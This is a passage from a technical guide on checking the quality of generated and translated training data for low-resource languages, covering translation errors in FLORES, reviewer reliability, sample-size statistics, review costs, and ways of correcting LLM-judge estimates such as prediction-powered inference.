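In *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022), a linguist and native Yoruba speaker checked part of the Yoruba text and found misspellings, inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks. Abdulmumin and colleagues later had volunteers review and correct FLORES in four languages. The table gives the share of sentences they corrected in the development and test parts.

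| Language | Development part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | not corrected | 8.2% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |

Some faults were serious. The Hausa text rendered the organisation Planned Parenthood as "planned parents", and the isiZulu text translated Whitehall, a street in London, as a white wall. A Northern Sotho sentence about a birth by Caesarean section implied that the baby was also the patient.

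The two Hausa figures, 63.4% and 6.9%, are hard to reconcile because they come from two parts of the same dataset. The corrected sentences in the test part needed about 40 edits per 100 words, compared with 19 in the development part. The reviewers of the test part may have corrected only the worst sentences. If so, much of the difference between the two figures comes from the reviewers rather than the translations.

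In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had one native speaker per language check the first 50 sentences of FLORES+. A critical error makes a sentence unfit for use.

| Language | Correct sentences | Critical errors | Sentences with spelling errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 7 | 76 | 83 |
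| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 29 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 10 | 40 | 71 |

In Jinghpaw, spoken mainly in northern Myanmar, a sentence about police asking protesters to return to the pavement had become an instruction to organise the houses blocking the road.

Taguchi and colleagues used two scores because the creators of FLORES hadn't explained exactly how they calculated theirs. The score by sentence is

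score = 100 × (3 × correct + 2 × minor + 1 × major) / (3 × all sentences)

where "minor" and "major" are the numbers of sentences with errors of that severity. The score by word subtracts 1, 5 or 10 points for each minor, major or critical error and divides the total by the number of words. Asante Twi would pass a threshold of 90 on one score and fail on the other.

Averages like these also hide the difference between many small faults and a few serious ones. Under the sentence formula, 40 perfect and 10 ruined sentences score 80, the same as 20 perfect sentences and 30 with one minor error each. For training data, the number of unusable examples is more informative than the average.

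Some of the translation problems came from the English source text. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, and the Japanese reviewer didn't know what a co-driver was. A rubric needs a label for originals that can't be translated naturally, because a better translator wouldn't solve that problem.

Developers should have a native speaker read the professional translations before using them as a standard. Bad translations can, for example, lower the back-translation score that developers treat as normal and lead them to set a cutoff so low that bad data passes.

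### Errors made by the reviewers

The developer should report reviewer agreement separately for each part of the rubric, because low agreement doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. The Estonian speakers who rated customer-support dialogues agreed only modestly on fluency, where taste matters. Low agreement on whether numbers had changed would be more worrying.

Reviewers can also mark acceptable dialect or spelling variants as errors. The South Azerbaijani reviewer reported spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences and said that an invisible character, which separates certain letters and shows how to pronounce a vowel, was consistently missing. Taguchi and colleagues note that spelling varies in modern writing, but their reviewer strongly disliked the versions without the character. The study had only one reviewer, so it can't show how many other speakers would mind. According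 to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, unfamiliarity with a dialect is one source of disagreement between human raters.

A reviewer may also pass the work to a chatbot or a translation program. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers used language models for their tasks. This estimate comes from a single experiment, and today's share may be quite different. In a language that models handle poorly, such a review misleads the developer, who pays for a human opinion and gets that of a model, possibly one with the same gaps as the generator.

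Some of the planted faults should be ones that popular chatbots and machine translators miss or silently correct. A reviewer who finds every other fault but none of these is probably using such a tool. Very short reading times and comments that repeat the same polished wording are also reasons for suspicion. The developer can ask the reviewer to explain a few decisions aloud in the language.

Mistakes that match a translation system's output can also suggest machine translation. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected it in the Hausa part of FLORES because much of the text was incoherent. They compared the text with new output from Google Translate and found few exact matches but several of the same wrong word choices. This isn't proof, because Google Translate has changed since and people can make the same mistakes.

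Even editors working in good faith can make a text worse. *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat, 2026) compared machine translations with Wikipedia editors' revisions of them, using 4,335 pairs in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. In three of the five languages, the annotators mostly preferred the machine translation.

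Wikipedia editors may change a text for reasons other than fluency, and a reader's preference doesn't show which version is more accurate. Still, the result is a reason not to automatically replace generated text with a reviewer's correction. A second speaker should compare the two versions without knowing which is which.

### Using a language model to help reviewers

A language model could save reviewers time by pointing them to likely errors. In *Trust but Check: LLM-Assisted Review of Human Translations in African Languages*, Belay, Ademtew and colleagues (2026) used one to audit human translations. According to the survey of language-model judges, however, the assisting model is itself unreliable in such languages. The survey cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found models unreliable at this job unless the prompt includes worked examples. It also cites research by Cheng and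 colleagues (2026) in which people trusted models that sided with them in difficult social situations, even when those people were clearly in the wrong. A translator may be just as ready to trust a model that approves the translation.

How much the objection matters depends on whether anyone reviews the text the model doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are faulty, and the model flags 30 of those and 90 sound ones. Reviewers who read only the 120 flagged translations can find 30 faulty ones, compared with about 12 if they read 120 chosen at random. But the 880 unflagged translations include the other 70 faulty ones, which the project will keep if it accepts unflagged text without review.

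A sensible arrangement is to use the model only to choose extra items for review, in addition to a random sample drawn without it. The developer should estimate the defect rate from the random sample. Reviewers should record their own scores before they see the model's comments, and the developer should keep both the first and the revised scores.

The developer can also test whether the comments help. Half the reviewers see the comments on one set of items with planted faults, and the other half see them on a second set. Some comments should be deliberately wrong, such as a claim that a correct verb ending is an error. If the reviewers find more faults but also accept many of the false comments, they are partly relying on the model instead of their own judgment.

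### When there aren't enough reviewers

Projects often find the fewest reviewers for the languages that need them most. *AFRICAPTION* (2025), which translated image captions into African languages, collected 102 ratings in Yoruba, 38 in Igbo, 37 in Hausa and only two in Ewe, which it describes as especially low-resource. Two ratings can reveal a problem, but they are too few to show that the Ewe captions are good.

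Njifenjou and colleagues had the same difficulty with MOUD, a set of generated conversations in English and 28 other languages. They couldn't find enough volunteers to rate large batches in every language, so they had GPT-4o judge 100 conversations for each combination of language and generator, along with many of the character descriptions behind them. People rated some of the same material, but only Spanish, Chinese, French, Vietnamese and Arabic had enough ratings to report, which leaves out all three languages the team classed as low-resource (Afrikaans, Swahili and Yoruba).

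GPT-4o and the human raters both ranked Llama-3.1-8B as the best of three generators in all five languages. This supports using GPT-4o to choose a generator for widely used languages. GPT-4o's scores were a less reliable measure of text quality. It gave Llama's Spanish conversations 4.67, while the human raters gave them 3.72. For Arabic, the two scores were almost equal.

GPT-4o gave Llama's conversations 4.61 in English but only 2.26 in Yoruba, where Gemma did slightly better. The team then used Llama for the whole dataset. Either the Yoruba conversations were bad or the judge couldn't assess them, and either is a reason to have a Yoruba speaker review them before training on them. The 102 ratings in AFRICAPTION show that Yoruba raters can be found.

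For a language like Ewe, a developer could look for reviewers at universities, at radio stations and in communities abroad before concluding that none are available. People who don't speak the language can still remove the crudest faults, as they did in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit. If no qualified speaker can review a sample, the developer should leave the language out of the training data, or at least label its data as unaudited and exclude it from any average quality score for the whole dataset.

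## Deciding how much to review and what it costs

Even a developer with qualified reviewers can rarely pay them to read more than a small sample, and has to estimate the defect rate of the whole dataset from it. The reliability of that estimate depends on how many examples the reviewers read and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. A random sample of 100 examples is about as reliable for a dataset of 9.5 million as for one of 10,000.

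### What a sample can establish

Suppose reviewers read n random examples and find no defects. If the true defect rate is p, the chance of this result is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the defect rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Even if reviewers find no defects in 100 examples, the defect rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 1,500 defective examples in a dataset of 50,000. To support a rate below 0.1%, they would need to read 3,000 examples without finding a defect.

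Reviewers usually find something, and each defect they find raises the number of examples they need to read. The table gives approximate sample sizes.

| Defects found | To support a rate below 3% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 160 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 210 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 350 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The developer should fix the sample size in advance, because adding examples until the bound looks good enough tends to produce a bound that is too low.

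Updesh's reviewers flagged one example in 500 for problematic content, a rate of 0.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 1.11%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one example in 20,000 to one in 90.

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every defect. If a test with planted defects shows that reviewers catch only 80%, the developer should divide the upper bound on the defect rate by 0.8. For a hundred examples in which reviewers found no defects, the upper bound is then 3.75%.

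### Why more ratings are not more examples

Updesh's 10,000 ratings cover only 2,000 examples, and a garbled answer is likely to get a zero for several qualities at once. Treating the ratings as independent gives an interval of 0.18% to 0.39% for the rate of zeros, based on the 27 observed, which is probably too narrow.

If every zero fell on a different example, the interval for the share of defective examples is 0.9% to 2.0%. If the zeros fell on as few examples as possible, about six were defective, and the interval is roughly 0.1% to 0.65%. The developer needs the count of defective examples to know which interval is closer. A second reader makes an example's label more reliable but adds no information about unread examples.

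Examples that share a source can also have the same faults. If a generator misunderstands a Wikipedia page, all ten questions it writes about that page may be wrong. Survey statisticians adjust for this with

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of sampled examples per source and r is the correlation between defects in examples from the same source. With 500 examples from 50 pages and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is only 179. The developer can avoid the problem by sampling no more than one example per page, prompt template or seed question.

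### A separate sample for each language

A random sample of 100 examples from a dataset with 13 equally large languages contains about eight per language. Even if all eight Odia examples are clean, the defect rate in Odia could be as high as 31%. If reviewers read 100 examples in each language and find no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate is 0.23% for the whole dataset but still 3% for each language.

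Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low grows with the number of languages, reaching as much as 49% with 13. A developer who wants 95% confidence in all 13 bounds at once should use about 5.6/n instead of 3/n.

The same reasoning applies to each kind of example. If safety examples make up 2% of the data, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them. Even if all ten are clean, the defect rate among safety examples could still be 26%.

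### The usual hundred examples

*AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of ten African languages and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to create lessons for English speakers, with about 6,500 to 7,600 training examples per language. As is common, native speakers then checked a random sample, in this case 100 examples per language. They judged whether each answer followed the request, was complete as a lesson, was accurate in its language and cultural content, and was coherent.

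Belay and colleagues describe reviewing 100 examples, 10% of a language's test set, as a "practical compromise" between the reviewers' workload and confidence in the data. They were right to sample each language separately. The number of examples reviewed matters much more than the percentage of the test set. Even if all 100 Zulu examples had been clean, about 200 of the 6,600 in the Zulu training data could still be defective. If five had been defective, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%.

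A sample of this size can show that a generator has failed in a language, but not that defects are rare. The preference pairs would need their own sample. In this dataset, Gemini wrote the preferred answers and smaller Llama and Gemma models wrote most or all of the rejected ones, so a pair's label depends partly on which model wrote each answer. A reviewer who reads single answers can't tell how often the smaller model's answer was better.

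### What the reviews cost

Chitale and colleagues paid each reviewer $2 per data point, which they describe as significantly more than the average for regular annotation work. They don't specify whether a data point is an example with all its ratings or a single rating. The first reading is more natural, but under the second, each example would cost about five times as much to review.

| Examples reviewed once | Cost at $2 per example | Cost at $2 per rating |
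|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 in the Updesh audit | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 3,000 in each of 13 languages | $78,000 | $390,000 |
| All 9.5 million in Updesh | $19 million | $95 million |

A second reader doubles these amounts, and an agency's fee and a coordinator's pay are extra. The calculations below assume $2 for one person to read one example and score it on the whole rubric.

When reviewers are paid per example, their hourly pay depends on how long each example takes. At $2 per example, a reviewer earns $24 an hour on examples that take five minutes but only $8 an hour on long dialogues that take 15, which gives reviewers a reason to hurry. The developer should time the reviews in the pilot and set a separate rate for each kind of example.

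Generating text costs far less than checking it. At the price Nyalang and Debbarma paid for their Kokborok translations, one $2 review costs as much as about 7,100 translated sentences. Those sentences were short, and a reviewer may have to read a whole dialogue. But even if the dialogue were a hundred times as long as one of those sentences, reviewing it would still cost much more than generating it.

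The number of available speakers can limit review more than money does. Updesh had 15 reviewers for five languages, or three per language on average. At five minutes per example, three people could read 3,000 examples in about 83 hours each. Reading all 683,000 examples in one language would take them about 12 years of full-time work. For a language like Ewe, where AFRICAPTION collected only two ratings, it may be hard to find three reviewers with even 83 hours each.

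### Correcting the judge's flag rate

A judge can label the whole dataset cheaply, but its flag rate isn't the defect rate. If reviewers have measured the judge's catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, the developer can correct for both. The earlier formula for the flag rate can also be written as

flag rate = pc + (1−p)f = f + p(c − f)

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by c − f gives

p = (flag rate − f) / (c − f)

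In the earlier example of a badly handled language, the judge flagged 16% of the examples, with a catch rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The corrected defect rate is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 30%, nearly twice the flag rate.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for language-model judges and notes that it assumes c is greater than f. If c equals f, the judge flags sound and defective examples equally often, so its flag rate contains no information about p.

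The result is very sensitive to c when c is close to f. The flag rate is 16% and the false-alarm rate is 10% throughout the table.

| Catch rate c | Corrected defect rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 16% | 100% |

If the judge catches 18 of 60 defective examples in a test, the developer would estimate c at 30%. But the 95% interval for c is about 19% to 43%, so the defect rate could be anywhere from 18% to 68%, even if f is known exactly.

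### When the judge makes the estimate worse

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this uncertainty. In the terms used here, the variance of the corrected defect rate is

[ flag rate × (1 − flag rate)/N + p²c(1−c)/d + (1−p)²f(1−f)/s ] / (c − f)²

where N is the number of examples the judge labelled, and d and s are the numbers of defective and sound examples in the human-labelled sample. The three terms in the brackets come from the uncertainty in the flag rate, in c and in f. A very large N makes the first term almost disappear but doesn't affect the other two. Dividing by (c − f)² magnifies whatever remains. If c − f shrinks by half, the variance roughly quadruples.

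Suppose native speakers label 500 random examples and find that 30% are defective. Their labels alone give the defect rate to within 4.0 percentage points. If the developer instead uses the labels only to measure a judge that flags 30% of defective examples and 10% of sound ones, and then corrects the judge's flag rate on the whole dataset, the margin of error grows to 15.6 points. The variance is 15 times as large, so this method would need about 7,500 human labels to match the precision of the 500 labels alone.

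Even with an accurate judge, the correction often fails to beat plain human labelling. If the judge is equally accurate on sound and defective examples, the formula by Lee and colleagues implies that the correction can win only when the judge is right at least 85% of the time, and at 85% only when about half the examples are defective. A judge that is right 95% of the time helps only if between 6% and 94% of the examples are defective, and good alignment data should have a defect rate below 6%.

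Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

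The correction remains valid even if the human-labelled sample has a different defect rate from the dataset, as long as c and f are the same in both. A developer can therefore add defective examples to the sample to measure c more precisely. But rates measured on planted errors, another generator's output or another language may not apply to the dataset.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large assessed two models' answers to biology exam questions, and c − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. If the false-alarm rate were the same for both, a developer who applied the Qwen rates to Gemma's answers would report about a quarter of the true error rate. In one of the paper's comparisons, reusing a judge's rates made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting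 c − f, with its own interval, for each model the judge evaluates. For alignment data, that means reporting it for each generator and each language.

Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether the defect rate is below a threshold, such as 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's two rates on a small human-labelled set and uses them in a statistical test that limits the chance of a false pass. With a weak judge, though, the test will leave many datasets without a clear verdict.

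### Prediction-powered inference

The correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, also uses them as direct evidence about the defect rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions, in fields such as astronomy and ecology. For a defect rate, the estimate is

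p = judge's flag rate on the dataset − (judge's flag rate on the sample − human defect rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 16% of the whole dataset. In a random sample of 500, it flags 75 examples (15%), while the native speakers find 145 defective ones (29%). The judge's flag rate is 14 points too low in the sample, so the estimated defect rate for the dataset is 16 + 14 = 30%.

The 95% margin is

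1.96 × √( variance of (judge − human)/n + variance of judge/N )

where n is the size of the human-labelled sample, and both judge and human labels count as 1 for defective and 0 for sound. If the judge usually agrees with the speakers, the differences are mostly zero and the margin is small. If it often disagrees, plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge a weight λ:

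p = human defect rate on the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on the dataset − judge's flag rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's labels, and setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For the weak judge in the example, it is about 0.31, so the estimate is 29 + 0.31 × 1 = 29.3%.

The next table compares the methods, assuming 500 human-labelled examples, a true defect rate of 30%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a very large dataset. The variance formulas come from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Margins are in percentage points, and human labels alone give ±4.0.

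| Judge's catch rate | Correction | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 15.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 29.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI is always more precise than the correction in large samples, and that for yes/no labels PPI++ with the best λ makes the most efficient use of the data. But both methods need the human-labelled sample to be random, so the estimates will be biased if the developer has added extra defective examples.

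With the weak judge, which catches 30% of defects, PPI++ reduces the variance by about 6%. The developer could get the same precision from 469 human-labelled examples as from 500 without the judge, which saves $62 at $2 each. A good judge also saves little when defects are rare. If 5% of examples are defective, a judge that catches 80% of defects and has a false-alarm rate of 10% replaces about a fifth of the human labels.

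Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the claim by Angelopoulos and colleagues that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals" holds only in large samples, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge's and the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The weak judge's correlation is 0.25, so PPI++ would start to help at about 19 labels. The developer would need about twice as many to use separate halves of the sample for choosing λ and estimating the rate, which Mani and colleagues recommend because reusing the same labels tends to make the intervals too narrow. The threshold is different for yes/no labels, but with several hundred of them, both the risk and the benefit of using PPI++ are small.

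Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reduction in their experiments was smaller. In a low-resource language, where the judge and the generator may be equally weak, a developer should budget for nearly the full number of human labels.

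### Choosing which examples to read

Developers review examples to estimate the defect rate and to find defects to fix, and the two purposes require different samples. In the badly handled language, 56% of flagged examples are defective, compared with 25% of unflagged ones. Finding one defect therefore costs about $3.60 among the flagged examples, $6.70 in a random sample and $8 among the unflagged ones.

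Reviewers who read only the flagged examples can't tell how many defects the judge missed. Suppose the judge flags 1,600 of 10,000 examples and reviewers find 900 defects among them. The other 8,400 could all be sound, all be defective, or anything in between, so the overall defect rate could be anywhere from 9% to 93%, and the judge could have caught anywhere from 100% to about 10% of the defects.

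A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the dataset into groups, drawing a random sample from each and weighting the results by the groups' real sizes. If 16% of examples are flagged, then

defect rate = 0.16 × (rate among flagged) + 0.84 × (rate among unflagged)

The table compares four ways to use 500 readings.

| Plan | Flagged examples read | Unflagged examples read | Defects found | Margin for the overall rate |
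|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 80 | about 420 | 150 | ±4.0 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 80 | 420 | 150 | ±3.9 points |
| Risk-based, half from each group | 250 | 250 | 203 | ±4.6 points |
| Flagged only | 500 | 0 | 281 | no estimate |

The proportional plan is exactly as precise as PPI++ with the same judge, and it needs no special software. The half-and-half plan finds a third more defects but has a slightly wider margin of error, which is often a good trade. The developer must apply the weights when estimating the defect rate, because without them 203 defects in 500 readings would give a rate of 41% instead of 30%.

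The groups can also be kinds of task, generators or levels of risk. Safety examples should always be their own group, because they are usually few and their defects do the most harm. If the developer samples some examples more heavily than others, they should record each example's chance of selection. An example with a 1-in-100 chance then counts as 100 examples in the estimate, and one with a 1-in-8 chance counts as eight.

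### A plan for 50,000 examples

Suppose a developer has 50,000 generated examples in one language, all of which have passed the automatic screens. Of these, 48,000 are ordinary instructions with answers and 2,000 are safety examples. The budget for reviewers is $6,000, which buys 3,000 readings at $2 each.

Before the review starts, the developer sets the rules for accepting the data. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate must be below 5% for ordinary examples and below 2% for safety examples.

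The guard model and the judge flag 400 safety examples as ones a person should always read. The budget covers two readings each for only 150, so the developer removes the other 250 from the dataset.

| Step | Examples | Readers for each | Readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid test for five candidates | 20 | 5 | 100 | $200 |
| Pilot | 30 | 3 | 90 | $180 |
| First round: random ordinary examples | 300 | 2 | 600 | $1,200 |
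| First round: random safety examples | 150 | 2 | 300 | $600 |
| Safety examples from the must-read list | 150 | 2 | 300 | $600 |
| Final round: new random ordinary examples | 400 | 2 | 800 | $1,600 |
| Final round: new random safety examples | 300 | 2 | 600 | $1,200 |
| Third reader for disagreements | 210 | 1 | 210 | $420 |
| Total | | | 3,000 | $6,000 |

At five minutes per reading, this is 250 hours of work, or about 83 hours each for three reviewers.

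In the first round, the reviewers find 36 defective examples among the 300 ordinary ones. That is 12%, with an interval of about 8.5% to 16%, so the data isn't yet fit to use. But 27 of the 36 have one of two recurring faults, an invented verb ending or a mistranslated unit. The developer searches the whole dataset for both faults and removes every example that contains either.

The final round needs new examples, because the developer has already used the first ones to choose the repairs. With 400 ordinary examples, the upper bound on the defect rate stays below 5% if the reviewers find no more than 12 defects. They find 11, which puts the bound at about 4.5%. If planted faults show that each pair of reviewers catches 95% of defects, the bound rises to about 4.7%, still below 5%. About 2,000 defective examples could remain among the ordinary ones.

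With 300 safety examples, the rule allows only one defect, and the reviewers find two. This doesn't prove that the safety data is bad, because a sample this small would fail such a strict rule about 44% of the time even if the true defect rate were just 0.5%. The developer can pay another $4,600 to have two people read the remaining 1,150 safety examples. If the budget is fixed, it is safer to keep only the 600 that reviewers have already read, without the defective ones.

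The judge has only a small role in this plan. If it is as weak as the one in the example, using it to estimate the defect rate would mean people read about 25 fewer of the 400 ordinary examples in the final round, saving $100 with two readers. It is more useful for choosing which safety examples people must read.

The developer could also spend the $6,000 on reading 3,000 ordinary examples once each and train only on those that pass. Chitale and colleagues cite LIMA, a 2023 project in English, as evidence that about 1,000 high-quality prompts can be enough. If 12% of the examples are defective, and a single reader catches 70% of those and rejects no good ones, about 2,750 examples remain, of which 3.9% are still defective. This dataset would be about as clean as the large one but less than a tenth of its size.

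## Testing whether the checked data trains a better model

The $6,000 in the last plan could buy either of two datasets with about the same defect rate, one of them more than ten times as large as the other. The developer can't tell from the defect rate which would train the better model, or whether a filter's choices helped. To find out, they have to train models on different versions of the data and compare the models' answers.

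### Designing the comparison

Suppose a filter reduces 50,000 examples to 42,000. A model trained on the 42,000 may differ from one trained on all 50,000 because its data is cleaner or because it has less data. To separate these effects, the developer also needs to train a model on 42,000 examples drawn at random from the original 50,000. Any real difference between this model and the one trained on filtered data comes from the filter's choices. Comparing it with the model trained on all 50,000 shows the effect of size.

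1. Train every model from the same base model with the same settings. Keep the base model in the comparison, because generated data can be worse than none.
2. Train at least three times on each set, changing the random seed, which controls choices such as the order of the examples.
3. Have native speakers write the test prompts from scratch. Include dangerous requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous.
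4. Have other native speakers compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Report each language and each kind of task separately.

Repeated runs are needed because results can vary significantly with random choices such as a model's starting values, according to earlier work cited in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026). If two runs on the same data differ by two points, a one-point gain from filtering could be due to chance. The test also needs enough prompts. If graders prefer the filtered model's answer 55% of the time, it takes about 400 comparisons, not counting ties, to rule out an even split.

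Few studies compare filtered and unfiltered sets of equal size, repeat the training with several seeds and use human votes to judge the results. *Learning from Many Voices* (2024), on literary translation, did so with three seeds and found that the filtered data worked as well or better. In English, *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) compared examples chosen by a judge with random samples. Models trained on the judge's choices did better, and 4,000 of those examples worked about as well as the full set, which was more than twice as large. But a language model also grades the benchmark it used, AlpacaEval 2.0.

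In a weak language, a tie between the two models is hard to interpret. The weak filter in the earlier example lowered the defect rate only from 30% to 25%, so the two smaller sets would have nearly the same share of faulty examples. Models trained on them could perform equally well even if the faults did serious harm. A better test of that harm is to compare a model trained on examples that native speakers have read and passed with one trained on the same number of unread examples.

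### Five ways to select examples in four African languages

Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested whether examples that a judge rates highly also train better models. They used two tasks, classifying news articles by topic and texts by sentiment, in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. For each of the eight combinations of language and task, or cells, Qwen2.5-14B wrote up to 192 labelled examples, and five selection methods each kept 64. A larger Qwen2.5 model judged whether the labels were correct. The researchers then trained a small classifier, XLM-R, on each set of 64 plus the same 64 examples from the original benchmark.

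The last column gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all the labels and runs from 0 to 1.

| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 examples, no selection | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality (AlpaGasus) | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and variety (DEITA) | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Rejection by rules, then random choice (CoSDA-EQ) | 83.6% | 0.133 |
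| Rejection by rules, then ranking (CoSDA-V2) | 90.4% | 0.163 |
| No generated examples | – | 0.116 |

The judge rated CoSDA-V2's labels correct most often, but the classifier trained on its data did no better than the one trained on unselected examples. Within each cell, the researchers ranked the five methods by judged label correctness and by the classifier's score. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.04.

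The study gives good reason not to treat a judge's scores as a measure of training value, but it is much weaker evidence that correct labels don't matter. No native speaker checked the examples, so the judge may have been wrong about which labels were correct. The researchers used one seed, and the 95% intervals for the gain over no selection include zero for both CoSDA-V2 (−0.079 to 0.078) and AlpaGasus (−0.020 to 0.093). Rank correlations between only five methods are also very noisy, and even their average over eight cells is uncertain by at least 0.35 in either direction.

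In three of the eight cells, the classifier had learned almost nothing. Four of the five methods scored 0.248 on Swahili sentiment, about what a classifier would get by calling every text neutral if 60% were neutral. Ha Xuan and colleagues argue that their finding becomes stronger without these three cells, because AlpaGasus's lead over CoSDA-V2 grows. But the correlation between the methods' average label correctness and their average scores also rises, from 0.10 to 0.50. Within individual cells, the correlation was positive in four of the five informative cells and negative in all three uninformative ones. The near-zero average correlation may therefore be largely due to classifiers that learned almost nothing.

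A strict filter needs far more candidates than the developer plans to keep, as the Amharic results show. One of CoSDA's rules tests whether a small edit to an example changes its label as expected, and only a third of the Amharic examples passed, or about 64 of 192. The other rules removed some of those, which left too few. CoSDA-V2 apparently filled the gap with rejected examples, because 61% and 41% of the examples it kept in the two Amharic cells broke at least one of its own rules.

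The study also tests classification rather than alignment training. Its models were trained on 128 examples to choose a label, while an assistant is trained on thousands to write whole answers. An ungrammatical sentence with the right topic label may be harmless to a classifier, but an assistant trained on it would learn to write ungrammatically.

### Filtered and unfiltered Hindi data

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to alignment. The team translated 200,000 English instruction examples and 200,000 preference pairs into Hindi, once with Llama-3.1-405B and once with Google Translate. They kept only translations that received full marks on every criterion from an Nvidia judge model, which removed half or more of each set. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter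 Hindi model on English data plus either the filtered or the unfiltered Hindi data.

| Hindi test | Llama, filtered | Llama, unfiltered | Google, filtered | Google, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 55.5% | 57.1% | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| School mathematics | 43.4% | 44.3% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| Conversation (1–10) | 4.97 | 4.51 | 4.62 | 5.01 |
| Open questions (1–5) | 4.37 | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.24 |

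Models trained on the unfiltered data did better than those trained on the filtered data in six of the eight comparisons, though most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The unfiltered set was at least twice as large, and the study did not test a random sample of it cut to the size of the filtered set. Size probably explains little, because in an earlier stage of the same study the scores stopped improving at about 60,000 Hindi examples. The simplest explanation is that the filter removed many good translations too.

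The quality of the translator mattered more than the strictness of the filter. Paul and colleagues also compared models trained, without preference training, on filtered sets of equal size, from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. The models trained on Llama's translations beat those trained on Google's in all 20 comparisons. When the models were trained on the unfiltered 200,000 examples, the Llama versions lost three of four comparisons. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a better generator than from a stricter filter.

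Hindi is much better supported than most of the languages discussed here. About 5% of the training data consisted of unsafe examples, all translated by Google. The tests did not cover safety, so nobody knows whether errors in those examples changed what the models refuse.

### Safety after training in Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, measured safety after training. They translated 10,000 English safety examples into Hausa with Google Translate, and human editors corrected 3,000 of the translations. The editors had to restore the harmful meaning in some rejected answers because machine translation tends to soften harmful language.

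The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either the corrected examples alone or all 10,000. They trained some models only to imitate the good answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They trained others further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Google's Gemini did all the grading.

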